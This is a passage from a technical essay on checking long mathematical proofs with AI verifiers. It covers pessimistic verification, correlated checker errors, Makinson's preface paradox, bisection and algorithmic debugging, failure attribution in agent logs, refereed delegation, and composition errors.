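An obvious way to lower b is to ask each question several times and combine the answers, but a majority vote is a poor way to combine them. Suppose the checker detects a subtle flaw in one run out of three. Over three independent runs, it detects the flaw in a majority of runs only 26 percent of the time, which is worse than a single run. It detects the flaw in at least one run 70 percent of the time.

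Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof if any run finds an error. When they compared this rule with majority voting, the vote hardly improved with more runs, while the pessimistic rule kept improving. They tried three versions of it:

- The whole-proof version reads the entire proof several times.
- The chunked version reads it once, in pieces of at most a fixed number of lines. The checker sees the full proof each time but judges only one piece.
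- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops at the first error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

The table gives results for two models on 300 AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are high only if the checker both accepts most sound solutions and rejects most flawed ones.

| Method | GPT-5 mini: score | GPT-5 mini: cost per solution | Qwen3-30B: score | Qwen3-30B: cost per solution |
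|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.78 | 0.6 cents | 0.52 | 0.13 cents |
| Twelve readings | 0.87 | 7.1 cents | 0.77 | 1.75 cents |
| Progressive, three rounds | 0.85 | 1.4 cents | 0.79 | 0.49 cents |

The progressive version did about as well as twelve full readings with less than a third of the computation. The chunked version's results varied more between problem sets. They improved as the chunks got smaller, but this version used as much computation on proofs with glaring errors as on other proofs, a waste the progressive version avoids.

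Pessimism also causes more false alarms. With GPT-5 mini, the progressive version raised the share of flawed solutions rejected from about 68 to 84 percent, but the share of sound solutions accepted fell from 92 to 86 percent. The drop could be much larger for a long split proof. If the runs are independent and each answer has a 0.1 percent chance of being a false alarm, asking each of 200 questions three times instead of once raises the share of sound proofs that fail from 18 to 45 percent, the same as asking 600 questions once.

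Some of the lost solutions may not have been sound. Huang and colleagues reread samples of solutions that the progressive checker had rejected but human graders had given full marks. Of 20 that GPT-5 rejected, they judged that 9 contained a critical error or a serious gap, 9 contained a minor error, and the checker had misinterpreted the other 2. With the weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 rejections came from misinterpretation. Another reader might be less generous, since they were assessing their own method. Still, the published false-alarm rates of strong models are probably too high.

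### Mistakes that repeat

If one run misses a flaw with probability b and runs were independent, k runs would all miss it with probability bᵏ. Three runs would cut a 20 percent miss rate to 0.8 percent, and a pass from all three would leave a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw. These figures are far too optimistic for three runs of one model, because a model that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again.

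Repeating a check that misses 20 percent of flaws helps enormously if every flaw has a 20 percent chance of being missed each time, but not at all if the checker always misses the same flaws. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) covers both extremes and the cases between them by giving each flaw its own probability α of being missed by a check. The chance that a flaw is missed by all k checks is then the average of αᵏ over all flaws. This is never less than bᵏ, where b is the average of α.

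Suppose the verdicts of two runs on the same flaw have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always agree. In Han's model, two runs then miss 8.8 percent of flaws, compared with 4 percent if the runs were independent. If α follows a beta distribution, a standard choice, three runs miss about 5 percent instead of 0.8 percent. Later runs help less because the flaws that earlier runs missed are mostly the deceptive ones. If every run misses certain flaws, adding runs cannot reduce the miss rate below the share of those flaws. If that share is 5 percent, a paper that passes, from the same 100 papers, still has at least a 2 percent chance of being flawed, however many runs are used.

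More checks can make a pass less trustworthy. In one of Han's examples, a single check accepts 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, yet after enough checks, nearly every answer that passes them all is wrong. This happens if almost every right answer eventually fails a check while a few wrong ones hardly ever do. The same might happen with proofs, since a specialist's sound argument may rely on a convention that the checker keeps flagging, while a smoothly written false proof goes unflagged. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the results show that mistakes shared across checks can have this effect, but not how common such mistakes are.

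The measurements suggest that they are very common:

- On the First Proof problems, extra runs raised the recall of the split method of Barkallah and colleagues only from 66 to 71 percent, whereas just two independent runs would have reached about 88 percent. The runs used the same rewritten version of each proof, so a flaw that the rewriting hid would have escaped all of them.
- Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.
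- *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy only from 74.7 to 77.5 percent.

Only the first of these concerns flaws in written proofs, but they all point the same way.

False alarms repeat too, so requiring every reading to accept a proof rejects fewer sound proofs than it would if the errors were independent. A single reading by GPT-5 mini accepted 92 percent of the sound solutions in the olympiad test. If twelve readings had erred independently, all twelve would have accepted only 38 percent of them. The score of 0.87 requires that all twelve accepted at least 77 percent, so the readings must often have objected to the same solutions. Some of those solutions presumably contained real errors that the graders had missed. The formula 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ may likewise overstate the problem if one misunderstood convention causes all the false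 alarms in a proof.

Adding a different model should help more than running the same one again, but perhaps not by much. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer are especially likely to make the same mistakes, and so are models that are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. So two strong models from different companies are still not independent checkers. A counterexample search by ordinary software, or a numerical test of a lemma, is less likely than a second language model to repeat the first one's mistakes.

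Iyengar shows that a majority vote among several models makes an accepted answer less likely to be right whenever the extra judges raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real AI judges met this condition on the competition problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Sorting the objections

So far, every objection has counted equally, but a checker may flag a misprint as readily as a false lemma. An author about to publish may want to know about both, though only the false lemma should decide the verdict on the theorem.

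Huang and colleagues deal with this in each question by telling the checker to pass a piece whose only faults are minor and easy to fix, and to mention those faults briefly. This keeps the combining rule simple, but a checker judging one piece can't always tell which faults are minor. Writing 2 where the correct constant is 3 does no harm in a lemma that needs only some finite constant, but it could ruin a later calculation that uses the 2.

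Barkallah and colleagues leave the overall verdict to a final reviewing model, which they call a calibrator. It receives all the objections at once, with a plain-language description of how strict to be. The user can ask for a referee's standard or a proofreader's without changing any of the local questions.

Suppose a calibrator dismisses 95 percent of a checker's false alarms but also mistakenly dismisses 5 percent of its justified objections. For a proof with 200 steps and a checker with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per step, the calibrator reduces the share of sound proofs that fail from 87 to about 10 percent. Its mistaken dismissals raise the share of flaws missed from 20 to 24 percent, and the chance that a passing proof contains a flaw from 8 to 9 percent. Most authors would gladly accept that trade. The trade would be much worse if the calibrator tended to dismiss subtle objections,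 which are the ones authors need most.

A calibrator also makes the overall verdict harder to explain. Under the simple rule, anyone can work out the verdict from the local verdicts and trace every failure to a specific claim. The calibrator adds a judgement made after reading the whole text, and that judgement may be swayed by the same persuasive passage that the local questions were designed to exclude. Leaving the calibrator out may be even worse, as it was on Hard2Verify.

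Requiring every dismissal to quote the passage that answers the objection, as in the First Proof experiment, can limit the damage. One could go further and turn each dismissal into a local question, such as "The lemma's constant should be 3, not 2. Does any step that cites the lemma use the value 2?"

### Hume's long sum and Makinson's preface

Hume observes in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that people can make mistakes in applying the rules of mathematics, even though the rules themselves are certain. A mathematician therefore does not fully trust a new proof at first. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, grows further when his friends approve, and is greatest when scholars in general accept it.

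Hume then reduces a long sum to additions of two numbers. If every such addition were certain, the total would be certain too, "unless the whole can be different from all its parts". But nobody is certain of a long sum, so Hume concludes that even a single addition is only very probable. In the notation used above, (1 − a)ⁿ can fall below 1 only if a is greater than 0.

He also says that merchants rely on the "artificial structure" of their accounts for more security than the accountant's skill provides. He presumably means double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction twice and requires the two sets of entries to balance. A tired clerk who reread his own entries instead would repeat more of his mistakes.

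Hume's next step is less convincing. He argues that we should doubt our estimate of our own reliability, then doubt that doubt, and so on, and that each new doubt reduces our confidence until none remains. But confidence can keep shrinking without approaching zero. For example, the product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … never falls below 0.89. Doubt about an estimate also doesn't always lower it. If b is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, a single pass is exactly as strong evidence as if b were known to be 20 percent. The doubt matters only for repeated checks, since two otherwise independent runs would then miss 5 percent of flaws on average instead of 4. Hume himself didn't think anyone could sincerely hold the sceptical conclusion.

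Makinson (1965) described the problem for ordinary books in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author believes every statement in her book, or she would have taken it out. She also knows that readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

Among the 100 papers, a 200-step proof that passes the check has an 8 percent chance of containing a flaw. If there is at most one flaw and it is equally likely to be in any step, each step has a 0.04 percent chance of being wrong. A reader can therefore be 99.96 percent confident in any given step but only 92 percent confident in the whole proof. With a longer or less carefully checked proof, she could reasonably believe each step and still expect the proof to contain an error.

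Makinson's tentative answer was that each belief can be rational without the whole set being rational. In the later *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (2012), he is more willing to let the author keep the inconsistent set. Deleting the admission of error would be overconfident, and cutting statements until she felt safe would leave a very thin book. He prefers that she keep rechecking for as long as the effort is bearable, and expects her to find fewer errors each time.

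He also explains how much confidence we lose by joining claims together. If the separate claims have probabilities ε₁, …, εₙ of being false, then

probability that at least one is false ≤ ε₁ + … + εₙ.

The inequality goes back to George Boole in 1854. For two claims, the exact probability that at least one is false is ε₁ + ε₂ minus the probability that both are false, so the sum is never too low.

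The bound holds even if errors are correlated, some verdicts are less reliable than others, or the verdicts come from different checkers. It also applies to false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of sound steps, at most 20 percent of sound 200-step proofs will be rejected. At 1 percent, the bound is 200 percent, which is uninformative because the share of proofs rejected can't exceed 100 percent.

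Without further information, we can't improve on the bound. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the claim "this ticket will lose" has a one-in-a-million chance of being false for each ticket. These chances add up to 1, and one of the claims is certain to be false.

To use the bound, we need the probability that a step is wrong after it has passed, which differs from b. In the example, b is 20 percent, while this probability is 0.04 percent for each step. Estimating it requires some idea of how often authors make mistakes, as well as how often the checker misses them.

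The list of possible failures must also be complete, but the failures can be of different kinds. Suppose each of 200 steps has a 0.01 percent chance of being wrong even though the AI answered yes, and a 0.01 percent chance that the question didn't match the text. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the decomposition left out something the proof needs. The chance of at least one failure is then at most 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 percent. More than half of that comes from the possible omission, which rechecking the 200 questions would not reduce.

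## Finding the flaw by bisection

A program worked in January and crashes in June. Its developers saved 1,024 new versions in between, and they want to know which change broke it. Testing the versions in order could take about a thousand tests. Starting with version 512 is much faster. If that version works, the bad change came later, and if it crashes, the bad change is in version 512 or earlier. Either way, 512 candidates are left. The next test leaves 256, and after ten tests only one is left.

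Programmers call this search bisection. Git, a system for storing versions of software, has a command for it. In *Fighting regressions with git bisect*, Couder (2009) tries the command on part of the history of Linux, and Git estimates that searching 10,928 versions will take about 14 steps. He also quotes Ingo Molnar, a Linux developer who used the command about once a day.

Bisection could also find a mistake in a long proof with ten questions instead of several hundred. But proofs rarely have all three things it needs: a known good end, a known bad end, and a question that someone can answer about any point in between.

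### What bisection finds

The good versions don't all have to come before the bad ones. Suppose the developers broke a program in version 2, repaired it in version 4 and broke it again in version 7:

| Version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Version 4 works, so the search continues between 4 and 8. Version 6 works and version 7 fails, so the search ends at the change from 6 to 7. The search maintains a loop invariant, like the one for binary search: the first version in the remaining range works and the last one fails. This holds however often good and bad versions alternate. The range keeps shrinking, so the search always ends with a working version next to a failing one.

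But it finds only one such pair. Missing the change in version 2 does no harm here, because somebody has already repaired it. If nobody had, every version from 2 onwards would crash, and bisection would find version 2. The developers would then fix that bug, see that the program still crashes, and have to search again, applying the fix to each old version before testing it.

If a version can't be tested, perhaps because it doesn't compile, Git tries another one nearby. If only untestable versions are left, it lists them all as possible sources of the bug. A checker that answered "can't tell" about part of a proof would leave a similar list of steps that might contain the flaw.

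### What to ask about a proof

Suppose an author knows that her 400-line proof contains a mistake. She could ask "Is everything up to line 200 correct?" and then repeat the question with a different line number, halving the range each time. The right answer is yes for any line before the first mistake and no from that line on, so nine questions are enough to find it. But the first question isn't local, since it covers half the proof. Later questions can assume the lines already passed are correct, so they cover about 100 lines, then 50, and so on. The checker reads about 400 lines in total, whereas checking every line in order would mean reading about 200 on average if the mistake is equally likely to be anywhere.

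Bisection of this kind therefore reduces the number of questions but not the amount of reading. It also puts the longest question first, where the checker is most likely to be wrong and a wrong answer does the most damage. A checker that correctly answers no has usually found the mistake already, so an AI allowed to answer in more than one word could just name the line.

"Does line 200 follow from the lines it cites?" is a local question, but we can't use it to bisect, because we can't tell from the answer whether the mistake is before or after line 200. In the √4 proof, five of the six answers are yes, and none of them indicates where the false lemma is.

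"Is line 200 true?" is also a local question, and we can bisect with it if we have a counterexample to the theorem. The assumptions are true of the counterexample and the conclusion is false, so the bisection has a true start and a false end. We then run the proof on the counterexample and ask whether each line is true of it.

### Horses of one colour

A well-known false proof by induction concludes that all horses have the same colour. One horse has the same colour as itself. Suppose any n horses have the same colour, and line up n + 1 horses. If we leave out the last horse, n remain, so they share a colour. If we leave out the first, n remain, so they also share a colour. Some horse belongs to both groups, so the groups have the same colour, and therefore all n + 1 horses do.

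In a stable with 16 horses, some black and some white, the claim "any n horses have the same colour" is true for n = 1 and false for n = 16. It is also false for n = 8, 4 and 2, because a group of any of these sizes could include both colours. Three checks are enough to find that the argument fails in going from one horse to two.

We can now run that step on two horses, a black one called Ada and a white one called Bess, with n = 1:

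| Line | What it means for Ada and Bess | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Without the last horse, the others share a colour | Ada has the same colour as herself | Yes |
| 2. Without the first horse, the others share a colour | Bess has the same colour as herself | Yes |
| 3. Some horse belongs to both groups | Ada and Bess are the same horse | No |
| 4. The two groups have the same colour | Ada and Bess have the same colour | No |
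| 5. All the horses have the same colour | Ada and Bess have the same colour | No |

Asking about line 2 and then line 3 locates the mistake. Line 3 is true of any row of three or more horses, since the ones in the middle belong to both groups. A checker that pictured a row of five would pass it, but a checker asked about only Ada and Bess is unlikely to get it wrong. Running a proof on a counterexample often turns a general question into one that a short calculation can settle. For example, √4 = 2/1 gives a = 2 and b = 1. The line a² = 4b² is then true because both sides are 4, but the line "4 divides a" is false.

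In a longer proof, a false line that follows a true one isn't necessarily where the mistake is. Line 201 may cite line 37 instead of line 200, and line 37 may already be false. So we check the lines that line 201 cites. If they are all true of the counterexample, the step to line 201 is faulty. Otherwise we pick a false one and check the lines it cites. The dependency graph has no loops, so we eventually reach a false line that depends only on true ones.

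A counterexample also exposes only the mistakes that affect it. If the proof treats odd and even numbers separately and the counterexample is odd, a mistake in the even case goes unnoticed. A bad reason for a true line, such as "because 6 is prime", also goes unnoticed.

### A doubted proof has no known bad end

Usually nobody has refuted the theorem. The author worries that her 400 lines contain a mistake and wants to find out whether the last line is true, so she can start the bisection from a known good point but has no known bad point to end it.

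Bisection assumes that the proof contains a mistake, so it picks out a line even when the proof is sound. Suppose the author of a sound 400-line proof asks whether everything up to a given line is correct. If the checker always answers yes, the search ends at line 400. If it raises a false alarm at line 200 and answers every later question correctly, the search ends at line 200. The author should then ask whether the line she ends up with follows from the lines it cites, and treat a yes as a sign of a false alarm.

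Bisection can start from a false claim partway through a proof, even though the theorem may still be true. If someone finds a counterexample to Lemma 4.1, the author can search for the flaw among the claims that the lemma depends on. For a program, the search can start from a failed test, and for a plan, from a failed rehearsal.

### Asking whether each result is right

The steps of a running program usually form a tree rather than a single chain, because functions call other functions, which call others in turn. In *Algorithmic Program Diagnosis* (1982) and his book *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983), Shapiro developed a way to search this tree. The debugger records what each call received and returned during a failed run, and prompts the programmer to judge whether particular results were right. If a call returned a wrong result but every call it made returned a right one, the fault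 is in its own code.

Suppose a customer orders two mugs at $30 each and a lamp at $40 from the shop that takes 10 percent off orders of $100 or more. Delivery costs $5, so the bill should be $95, but the program returns $105. Each call below is indented under the one that made it:

```
bill(order) = $105
    subtotal(order) = $100
        price(2 mugs) = $60
        price(1 lamp) = $40
    discount($100) = $0
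        rate($100) = 0%
    delivery(order) = $5
        weight(order) = 3 kg
```

Shapiro's divide-and-query method checks the call whose branch contains closest to half of the remaining suspects. Of the eight calls here, the largest branch under `bill` is `subtotal`, with three. The subtotal of $100 is right for this order, so the whole branch drops out and five calls remain. `discount` and `delivery` now have branches of two calls each, and we pick `discount`. Its result, $0, is the wrong discount on $100, so everything outside that branch drops out. The next check shows that 0 percent is the wrong rate for $100. Since `rate` makes no calls of its own, the fault must be in `rate`, where the author wrote `total > 100`. If 0 percent had been right, the fault would have been in `discount`.

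This took three questions, none of which included any code. A shop manager or an AI that knew the shop's terms could have answered them.

The method is fast only if the tree has branches of a suitable size. If `bill` made 100 direct calls and none of them made further calls, each yes would eliminate only one call. A theorem that cites 100 short lemmas would cause the same problem in a dependency graph.

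Git also has to handle branches, because developers often work in parallel and merge the results. In one of Couder's examples, versions A, B and C form one branch and D and E another. The two merge in F, followed by G and H, and H is bad. Git tests C first, which leaves three suspects (A, B and C) if C is bad and the other five if it is good. Any other choice could leave six or more. If C is bad, Git can rule out D and E without testing them, because C doesn't contain them and so they can't explain why it fails. Similarly, a search below a false lemma can ignore the rest of the proof for now, but the rest may have its own flaws.

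Delta debugging, developed by Andreas Zeller, is for failures whose possible causes have no order, or that have several causes together. It looks for a smaller set of changes that still produces the failure. A person could also use it to find out why a set of premises can't all be true. Suppose that, of eight premises, only the third and seventh conflict. Premises 1 to 4 are consistent, and so are 5 to 8, so testing each half alone doesn't find the conflict. Delta debugging then tries removing smaller groups. The conflict remains without premises 1 and 2, so they can be dropped. It disappears without 3 and 4, so at least one of those has to stay. Repeating this leaves only premises 3 and 7.

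### When some answers are wrong

If each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Ordinary bisection never revisits an answer, so a single mistake sends the search permanently into the wrong half. When each of 200 steps is judged separately, a mistake affects only the verdict on that step.

A better search keeps a probability for every candidate. According to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015), Horstein analysed a rule of this kind, which always asks about the point that divides the probability in half. Suppose the first test finds that version 512 is bad. Versions 1 to 512 now share 90 percent of the probability, and the other 512 share 10 percent. The halfway point is near version 284. If that version tests good, the probabilities become about 10 percent for versions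 1 to 284, 72 percent for 285 to 512, and 18 percent for the rest. The second answer makes it more likely that the first was wrong, and if later answers also conflict with the first, the search will return to the versions after 512.

The number of questions this takes comes from information theory. A reliable yes or no to an evenly balanced question supplies one bit of information. If the answer is wrong with probability p, some of that bit is lost to uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The loss is

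H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

so each answer supplies at most 1 − H(p) bits, which is also the capacity of a communication line that flips a proportion p of the bits sent through it. At a 10 percent error rate, H(p) is about 0.469, which leaves 0.531 bits per answer. Identifying one of 1,024 versions takes 10 bits, so the search needs about 10/0.531 ≈ 19 questions. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) notes that, for large numbers of candidates, this many questions on average is both necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that approaches 1.

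With only 1,024 candidates, there is also a sizeable overhead. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a bound from an algorithm that Burnashev and Zigangirov published in 1974. To find one of n candidates with a probability δ of naming the wrong one, the algorithm needs on average at most

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p))

questions. For 1,024 versions and a 1 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 37. Cutting the chance of failure to 0.1 percent adds only about six more. The simpler approach of asking each of the ten questions up to nine times and taking the majority answer is about as reliable, but it needs about 56 questions on average even if we move on as soon as five answers agree.

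These figures assume the same error rate everywhere. In 2007, Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg studied a more general problem, in which the chance of a "no" can vary from point to point as long as it never falls along the way. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) takes up the same problem. This model fits the question "Is everything up to line k correct?" quite well, because a longer stretch gives the checker more opportunities for a false alarm.

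Suppose a proof has 200 steps and its only flaw is in step 150. The checker wrongly flags 1 percent of correct steps, misses 20 percent of flaws, and rejects any group of steps in which it flags at least one. It would reject the first 100 steps 63 percent of the time, even though they are all correct. Repeating the check and taking the majority result would make this error more likely. The flaw can still be found because the chance of rejection jumps from 78 percent for the first 149 steps to 96 percent for the first 150. A search for the point where that chance passes 87 percent would find the flaw, but choosing that threshold requires knowing the checker's error rates.

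Noisy search also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. If the checker misses the flaw in step 150 every time, asking more questions only makes the search assign a higher probability to the wrong place.

### Tests with language models

Most experiments on bisection with language models use logs of failed runs by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in steps, such as looking up facts on the web and combining them. These logs are machine-written, but the end of each one is known to be bad because the task failed. The goal is usually to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

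Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, annotated 184 such failures and compared three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or did a binary search. In the binary search, it read the log, chose the half it thought contained the mistake, and repeated this on that half until one step was left.

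None of the methods worked well. On logs of at most ten steps, without the correct answer to the task, binary search found the exact step 16.6 percent of the time, step-by-step checking 15.3 percent and whole-log reading 13.5 percent, all below the 19.1 percent expected from random guessing. On the 58 longer logs, of up to 130 steps, binary search was right about 7 percent of the time. It used about 35,000 tokens per log, compared with 17,000 for whole-log reading and 88,000 for step-by-step checking. Binary search should use about twice as many tokens as whole-log reading, since it reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter and so on.

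Newer models do better on short logs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with three recent models, and binary search was the best of the three methods with all of them. But it found little difference between the methods on a second collection, Who&When Pro, which was made by planting an error in each of many successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected much longer runs that had failed without planted errors. The table shows how often one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the exact step.

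| Failed runs | Whole log | Step by step | Binary search | Tracing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (184 runs, median of 10 steps) | 14.7% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 48.9% |
| Who&When Pro (300 runs, planted errors) | 68.3% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 76.3% |
| LongRCA-Mini (200 runs, average of 162 steps) | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 28.0% |

Accumulated mistakes may be enough to explain why binary search lost its lead on the long runs. A ten-step log takes between three and four halvings, and a 162-step log takes more than seven. A model that chose the right half 73 percent of the time would find the faulty step in about 35 percent of the short logs and 10 percent of the long ones, close to the actual results. The fit is rough because log lengths vary within each collection and the tasks differ too. Other models also did poorly on the long runs. GPT-5.6 Sol found the faulty step 15.5 percent of the time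 with binary search and 17 percent when it read the whole log.

Choosing which half to search is hard because a failure may become visible far from its source. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) makes this point about multi-step reasoning, where the first step that looks wrong may come after the one that caused the error. In the full LongRCA collection, the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end of the run. Two human annotators of the same run agreed on the exact step only 40 percent of the time before experts settled the differences.

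The methods in the last column work more like Shapiro's. Deng and colleagues had the model record which steps used which earlier results, pick out suspicious steps, and trace their sources and consequences. The method used on LongRCA-Mini finds suspicious steps and checks whether the error was already in the instructions that led to them. Each result comes from the paper that introduced the method, so independent tests might be less favourable. Still, following dependencies seems a better use of a language model than asking it to choose between two halves of a log.

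Another option is to replace the model's judgement with an experiment. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the first error in machine-written solutions to problems with known answers. They cut a solution off in the middle and had a model complete it several times. If any completion reached the right answer, they treated the first half as correct and searched the second half; otherwise, they searched the first. In their example, completions starting after step 4 succeeded a quarter of the time, those after step 6 half the time, and those after step 7 never, so they placed the first error in step 7.

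For a solution of M steps, with k completions at each point tested, bisection takes about k log₂ M completions, while testing every step takes kM. Luo and colleagues used it to label over 1.5 million steps for training another model. But the completions can mislead. The model may correct an earlier mistake or reach the right answer by luck, and it may also fail from a correct beginning. If each completion from a correct beginning has a 10 percent chance of success, eight completions will all fail 43 percent of the time. The method also needs a final answer to compare with, which a proof of a new theorem does not have.

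### Letting two parties narrow down a dispute

Bisection is at its most reliable when two parties disagree about a long calculation, because the question in the middle is then whether their records match. Suppose both start with 3 and double it eight times, but one ends with 768 and the other with 688:

| Doublings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 | 768 |
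| Second party | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 86 | 172 | 344 | 688 |

A judge asks both sides for their number after four doublings, and they agree on 48. They disagree after six doublings, and also after five. The dispute is now whether twice 48 is 96 or 86, which the judge can work out. With a billion steps, the judge would need about 30 comparisons and would still carry out only one step.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) applies this idea to a weak computer that delegates work to several powerful servers. The weak computer is certain to get the right result as long as at least one server is honest, even if it doesn't know which one. A dishonest server gains nothing by changing its claims partway through. If the second party had claimed 192 after six doublings, the dispute would have moved to the last two, and it would have had to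 defend a false doubling there. If both parties give the same wrong result, the method misses the error because there is no dispute for the judge to settle.

A real program's state may fill gigabytes of memory, so the servers send short digital fingerprints of it instead. A later paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a working version for Windows programs, which was tested on commercial cloud servers. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* uses a program on a blockchain as the judge.

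A person could settle a dispute between two AI checkers in a similar way. If one accepts a proof and the other rejects it, the first splits the argument into ten claims and the second names one that it rejects. They then do the same with the argument for that claim. Three rounds narrow a thousand steps to a single inference, which the person judges.

Bisection works less well for proofs than for calculations. In a calculation, an honest server can always compute the right intermediate state, so it can find where to object. With a proof, an AI might correctly suspect that the argument fails without knowing which of the ten claims is wrong. The person must also be able to judge the last inference, and whether a step follows is less clear-cut than whether twice 48 is 96.

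## Errors that appear when correct pieces are joined

A composition error is an error in the whole text that remains even though the true answer to every local question asked is yes. A checker can correctly answer yes to all 300 local questions about a proof, and the theorem can still be false. The argument about √4 and half of √4, in which each claim cites the other, contains a composition error. A better checker would not find it, because the answers are already correct, so finding it requires asking another question.

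### When correct answers are enough

Correct yeses do establish the theorem if the questions cover four conditions:

1. Each claim follows from its stated premises and the claims it cites.
2. Wherever one claim cites another, it uses no more than the other claim states, and the other claim's premises hold at that point.
3. No claim depends on itself, directly or through other claims.
4. The last claim is the theorem, with the same assumptions and the same conclusion.

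The proof is by induction along the dependency graph. We call a claim true if its conclusion holds whenever its premises do. By condition 3, we can list the claims so that each comes after everything it cites. The first claim cites nothing, so it is true by condition 1. Suppose the first k claims are true. The next claim cites only claims among those k. By condition 2, the premises of the cited claims hold where the next claim uses them, so it can rely on their conclusions, and it is true by condition 1. Every claim is therefore true, including the last, which is the theorem by condition 4.

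Checking these conditions doesn't take many questions. If each of 300 claims cites three others on average, the AI answers 300 questions about steps, 900 about citations, and one about the theorem. A short program can check condition 3 without an AI by looking for loops in the graph.

A composition error can therefore occur only where nobody checked one of the conditions. Condition 2 is probably the easiest to overlook, because authors write "by Lemma 4.2" without restating the lemma.

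### A lemma that grew between its proof and its use

A machine-written solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad contains an error of this kind. Lemma 4.2 establishes only that the set S cannot contain both d and −d, but the proof of Lemma 5.1 treats all nonzero members of S as having the same sign.

Someone splitting this solution might write one question about the proof of Lemma 4.2 and another that begins "All nonzero members of S have the same sign. Must Lemma 5.1 hold?" If the rest of both proofs is sound, the correct answer to each is yes. The missing question is whether Lemma 4.2 implies that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, and the answer is no.

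Barkallah and colleagues' checker caught the error because its question about Lemma 5.1 included the actual statement of Lemma 4.2, which made condition 2 part of the question.

Searching for a counterexample might not have worked here. The problem asks how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single function f in a certain class of functions on the rational numbers. The answer is at most two, and one of them is always 0. If S is the set of these values, as seems likely, it has at most one nonzero member, so its nonzero members do all have the same sign, as the solution assumed without proof.

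### Four more errors, in two lines each

In each example below, both lines are correct when read as their authors meant them, or as steps from what they cite.

| Error | The two lines | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A term changes meaning | Section 2, where natural numbers start at 0: "Some natural number n equals 2n." Section 5, where they start at 1: "Dividing n = 2n by n gives 1 = 2." | Does "natural number" mean the same in both sections? |
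| A constant depends on a later choice | "Given x, there is a constant C larger than x." "Since C is larger than x whatever x is, C is larger than every number." | Can we choose C before we know x? |
| A case is missing | "If x > 0, then x² > 0." "If x < 0, then x² > 0." (The theorem is that x² > 0 for every number x.) | Is every number either above or below 0? |
| Two papers cite each other | Paper A: "P follows from Q, which is Theorem 3 of Paper B." Paper B: "Theorem 3 follows from P, which is the main result of Paper A." | Does the proof of Theorem 3 rely on P? |

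Copying the cited statement word for word doesn't help with the first error, because the words are the same in both sections. The question must also include the definition that applied where the author proved the statement.

An error similar to the one about the constant appears in a famous proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1821. The theorem says that if infinitely many continuous functions have a finite sum at every point, the sum is continuous too. As mathematicians now read the theorem, it is false. For x from 0 to 1, take the sum x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …, whose first n terms add up to xⁿ. The total is 0 for every x below 1 but 1 at x = 1, so it is not continuous. For any x below 1, the partial sums eventually stay within 0.1 of the total. This takes 4 terms when x is 0.5, 22 when x is 0.9, and 230 when x is 0.99. The proof needs a single number of terms that works for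 every x, but no such number exists.

A missing case is hard to spot because the faulty step, the assumption that the cases cover everything, often has no sentence of its own. An author who has dealt with two cases moves on, so splitting the text sentence by sentence produces a check for each case, and both pass, but nothing checks whether there are other cases. Adding the unwritten step to the decomposition fixes this.

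The loop through two papers doesn't appear in either paper's dependency graph, since each graph ends at results from elsewhere. Both papers would also satisfy Sun's rule that an outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source. Such a loop could arise innocently. Suppose the first version of Paper B proves Theorem 3 directly, and Paper A cites it. The second version of Paper B then replaces that proof with a much shorter one that relies on Paper A. If Paper A specifically cites version 1 of Paper B, there is no loop, because that version contains a complete proof.

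### Kempe's two recolourings

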